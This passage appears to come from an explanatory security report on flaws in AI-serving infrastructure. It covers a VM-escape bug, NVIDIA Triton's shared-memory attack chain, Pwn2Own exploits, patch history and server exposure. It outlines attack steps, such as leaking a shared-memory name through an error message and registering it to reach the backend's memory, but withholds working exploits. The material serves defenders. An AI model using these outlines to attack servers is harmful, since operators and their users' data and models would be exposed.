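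In October 2026, a flaw called PwnEscape showed that this barrier can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a challenge set by Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine. Specially made network packets sent from inside a virtual machine triggered a bug in the host kernel's networking code. Each outgoing packet could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and an attacker could keep sending them.

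Yibelo demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service, and Vercel confirmed it. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed the host with two packets and eventually took control of it. The kernel's maintainers scored the flaw 9.3. There is no sign of real attacks, and Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. But almost every large cloud relies on the same layer of the Linux kernel to separate customers, and the developer who wrote the fix called it only partial.

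There was at least one other escape like PwnEscape. At the 2026 contest, a researcher from the security company STARLabs broke out of VMware ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, and ran code across the boundary between customers, according to Trend Micro. That exploit won $200,000, four times the top award for the Container Toolkit. The difference suggests that the organizers consider a hypervisor escape considerably rarer or more valuable than a Container Toolkit escape, though it is only a rough guide because prizes reflect a target's importance as well as its difficulty.

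Wiz's advice is still sound, but following it gives less assurance. With a virtual machine, the boundary between customers no longer depends on the Container Toolkit, which researchers have broken repeatedly, once with a three-line Dockerfile. It depends instead on the hypervisor and the parts of the host kernel that a virtual machine can reach. Those parts can also contain serious flaws, and AI may be making them easier to find. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, with people directing the work and checking the results. A provider that follows Wiz's advice would still be wise to keep other customers' credentials off the host, because an attacker who escapes the virtual machine will look for the same things that Wiz found at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

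## The Triton Inference Server vulnerability chain

According to Wiz, a C++ component in Triton's Python backend handles each request, while a separate "stub" process loads and runs the model's code. The two processes exchange data quickly through shared memory, a region of the machine's memory that more than one process can open. On SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, shared memory can take up half of a machine's memory, according to AWS's *Resources for using Triton Inference Server with Amazon SageMaker AI*.

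A process opens a shared memory region by its name, so the Python backend's security depended on keeping its region's name private. The region held internal messages and control data as well as the models' inputs and outputs. Since several other backends rely on the Python backend, a server could have one of these regions even if its operator had never set up a Python model.

Triton has a separate shared-memory feature for clients. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* describes how a client creates a region, registers it with Triton, and refers to it in later requests. Triton reads input from that region or writes output to it, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. For ordinary system memory, this only helps a client on the same machine, but a remote client could also register a region because registration took just a network request.

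### From an error message to the backend's memory

The attack began with a request too large for the backend's private shared memory region. Triton returned an error message that contained the region's full name.

The attacker could then take the name from the error message and register it through the client feature. Triton accepted the name because it did not check whether the region belonged to a client or to the server. After that, ordinary inference requests could use the backend's private memory for their input or output, which let the attacker read and change that memory.

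Wiz described two ways to get from there to running code on the server, but withheld the details of both. The backend's internal data includes pointers, which record where other data is in memory. An attacker could change one to make the backend read or write outside the shared region. An attacker could also forge the messages that the backend's processes send each other and get the backend to act on them.

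The three CVE entries don't match these steps exactly. CVE-2025-23320 (scored 7.5) is clearly the leak. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* gives NVIDIA's description, in which a very large request exceeds the shared memory limit and may disclose information. The other two are out-of-bounds flaws, in which a program accesses memory outside the area meant for it. CVE-2025-23319 (8.1) is a write that might lead to remote code execution, according to INCIBE, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) describes a read that might disclose information (5.9). These two probably cover the later part of the attack, but NVIDIA's descriptions don't mention the client feature, so no CVE obviously corresponds to the missing check on who owned a region.

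NVIDIA rated the leak as easier to exploit than the read. In the ratings that MITRE and OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) list, the two differ only in attack complexity, which is low for the leak and high for the read.

### Evidence that a takeover was possible

Wiz used the phrase "AI Server Takeover" in its title, but wrote in the text that the chain can "potentially" give a remote attacker complete control. The post shows the leaked name and explains how to reach the private memory, but doesn't demonstrate code running on a server. Some coverage was less careful. In *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, Kovacs wrote for SecurityWeek that an attacker can chain the flaws to execute code and take complete control. Wiz may well have withheld a working exploit, as it did with the first container escape, but the post alone doesn't establish that.

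Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025, the first day of Pwn2Own Berlin. On the same day, its team tried to exploit Triton at the contest and could not get the exploit working in the time allowed, according to Childs. It is tempting to connect the two, but neither Wiz nor the organizers have said whether the team used the same chain. Running out of time also doesn't mean that an exploit can never work. (Wiz did succeed against the Container Toolkit two days later.)

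Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure provided better evidence on May 16, when they exploited Triton with a chain of four bugs. Childs called it the first full win against the server, and they earned $30,000. Their chain seems to have started with the same leak Wiz found, because Vulners' *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) links their leak to CVE-2025-23320.

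They also found that a crafted internal message could write past the end of a buffer. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) explains that an attacker could combine this flaw with others to run code as root without logging in. This resembles the second of Wiz's two routes, but the chains were not identical. The team also reported a read flaw, which Vulners' *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) links to CVE-2025-23333, a CVE that is not among Wiz's three. Still, two groups found the same leak independently and one of them exploited the server in public, so Wiz's "potentially" looks cautious.

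### Bugs that NVIDIA knew about

Seven teams attacked Triton at the contest. Wiz and STAR Labs ran out of time. According to Childs, four others had working exploits: Summoning Team, Viettel Cyber Security, FuzzingLabs and, on the last day, FPT NightWolf. But each used a bug that NVIDIA already knew about but had not yet patched, so each team received $15,000, half of what Qrious Secure won.

*Breaking AI Inference Systems*, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's talk about FuzzingLabs' part in the contest, explained why this happened so often. When NVIDIA saw that Triton and the Container Toolkit were on the list of targets, it assigned four engineers to audit them. The engineers found more than 20 bugs, but the contest took place before NVIDIA had released all the fixes.

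FuzzingLabs' own bug was much simpler than Wiz's chain. Triton put a model's name into the command that started its Python backend process without checking the name for special characters, so an attacker could add commands through a crafted name. The team used this to gain root access remotely. NVIDIA released a fix for the bug, CVE-2025-23316 (severity score 9.8), in September 2025, four months after the contest. An attacker had to ask the server to load a model under the crafted name, but NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* states that changing models on a running server is off by default. The exploit therefore probably worked only on servers whose operators had turned this on.

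The organizers did not say whether the four teams had found the same bug or different ones. Either way, at least five teams could exploit a fully updated Triton server in May 2025.

### Which servers an attacker could reach

Unlike attacks on the Container Toolkit, the Triton chain required only network access. Anyone who could send the server the necessary requests could try it without an account or help from anyone inside the organization.

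NVIDIA's deployment guide describes Triton as a component for a trusted internal network, behind a gateway that checks who is calling and passes on only valid requests. According to the guide, the developer who deploys Triton is responsible for the security of the whole system. This design is common, but Triton's defaults did little to protect anyone who skipped the gateway. The prebuilt server enabled all functions, including the shared-memory ones, and Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* notes that authentication was optional for most functions and off by default.

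A gateway would also have to filter requests by function. The oversized request that started Wiz's chain went to the ordinary inference function, which any public service built on Triton has to offer in some form. Registering a shared memory region is a separate function that outside users rarely need. A gateway that forwarded only inference requests should therefore have stopped the chain at its second step, even if the error message had leaked, while one that forwarded everything would have helped much less. Limiting the size of requests might also have prevented the leak.

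There is little data on how many servers were open to the internet. Bitsight's *Nvidia Triton Inference Server Global Footprint* lists 66 observations, 31 of them in the United States. The count is undated and comes from one scanner that recognized only one version of Triton, so the true number could be considerably higher. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* (2025) says more than 25,000 companies use Triton, without giving a source. The two numbers are compatible if most companies keep Triton on internal networks, as NVIDIA intends. Wiz published estimates of 35% and 37% for the container flaws, but no similar estimate for Triton.

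Counting servers that identify themselves as Triton also misses those behind another product. In April 2025, Trend Micro reported that several organizations had left NVIDIA's Riva speech services open to anyone, without authentication. In some configurations, this also exposed the Triton server behind them to attack. An attacker who has already broken into another machine on the network can still reach an internal server.

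After a takeover, the attacker could steal the models, read the data that users send, change the models' answers, or use the server to attack other systems. Triton often runs in a container, but most of these attacks do not require escaping it, because the models and requests are inside it too. The two Toolkit flaws would not have been an obvious next step, since Triton's container is already running by then. Operators could limit the damage by running Triton as the restricted user that NVIDIA includes in its prebuilt containers, because the attacker's code would then have only that user's permissions.

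### The August 2025 update

NVIDIA released the fix on August 4, 2025, 81 days after Wiz's report. Operators needed version 25.07 of both Triton and the Python backend. The bulletin covered 17 vulnerabilities. According to BeyondMachines' list, NVIDIA had already fixed eight of them in versions 25.05 and 25.06. Three of the other flaws had higher severity scores than any in Wiz's chain, including one rated 9.1 that let an attacker open a remote command line through crafted web requests.

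Neither NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for August nor Wiz's post explains how version 25.07 broke the chain. The fix may have been incomplete. Six weeks later, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September described a flaw in which an attacker could corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing the shared memory region used by the Python backend". This closely resembles the first two steps of Wiz's attack, although NVIDIA listed only denial of service as the possible result. The description is too short to show whether 25.07 had left part of the original problem unfixed or someone had found a new method of attack. The UAE Cyber Security Council told users to update to version 25.08.

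NVD's *CVE-2024-0088 Detail* records an earlier flaw in the shared-memory functions that could lead to denial of service and data tampering. In April 2026 NVIDIA took the more reliable approach of turning the client shared-memory feature off by default, according to *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04*. NVIDIA had done much the same with the Container Toolkit's compatibility libraries, though the Triton change came more than eight months after Wiz's disclosure. Release 26.04 also began checking the names of models as Triton loads them, a sensible precaution after FuzzingLabs' exploit.

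### The Trail of Bits findings

Version 25.07 also fixed two flaws that an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits had found in their first month there. The engineer was practicing with a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and chose Triton because it was a Pwn2Own target.

The tool flagged the way Triton reserved memory for incoming web requests. Triton took this memory from the stack, a small area for a program's current work, and reserved more of it the more pieces the request's data was in. Normally there is one piece, so the engineer at first considered the problem theoretical. But HTTP allows a client to send a request in any number of tiny pieces. A request of about 3 MB, split into enough pieces, overflowed the stack and crashed the server. At least one of the two bugs was more than five years old.

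NVIDIA scored both flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, at 9.8. The engineer also built a test system to look for a way to run code and found some promising leads, but did not succeed. The scores here are a poor guide to what researchers had achieved, because the two highest in the bulletin went to flaws publicly shown only to cause a crash, while the flaws in a chain that gave access to the server's private memory scored between 5.9 and 8.1.

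Trail of Bits argued that code execution was still a realistic outcome, citing Wiz's disclosure. The disclosure is weak support because Wiz's attack went through the Python backend's shared memory, not the handling of web requests. The fix is better documented than the one for Wiz's chain. NVIDIA moved the data to a larger area of memory, made Triton return an error if it cannot reserve enough, and added tests to keep the mistake from recurring.

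### Later flaws and reports of attacks

Version 25.07 is now well out of date. On May 19, 2026, NVIDIA published another bulletin with fixes in version 26.03, which Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) summarizes. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), the worst flaw let an attacker bypass authentication and possibly run code, and scored 9.8 for severity. The public description doesn't specify which authentication the flaw bypassed, but operators who had restricted Triton's functions to trusted users may have had less protection than they thought. By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed vulnerabilities in versions up to 26.06.

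No public source reports that criminals have attacked Triton through Wiz's chain. As of August 6, 2025, only two days after the disclosure, CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23334. heise online's *AI Tools*, which covers a set of Triton flaws from 2026 that mostly allowed crashes, also reports no signs of attacks. But it adds that it was unclear how administrators could recognize a server that had already been attacked, so the lack of reports is only modestly reassuring.
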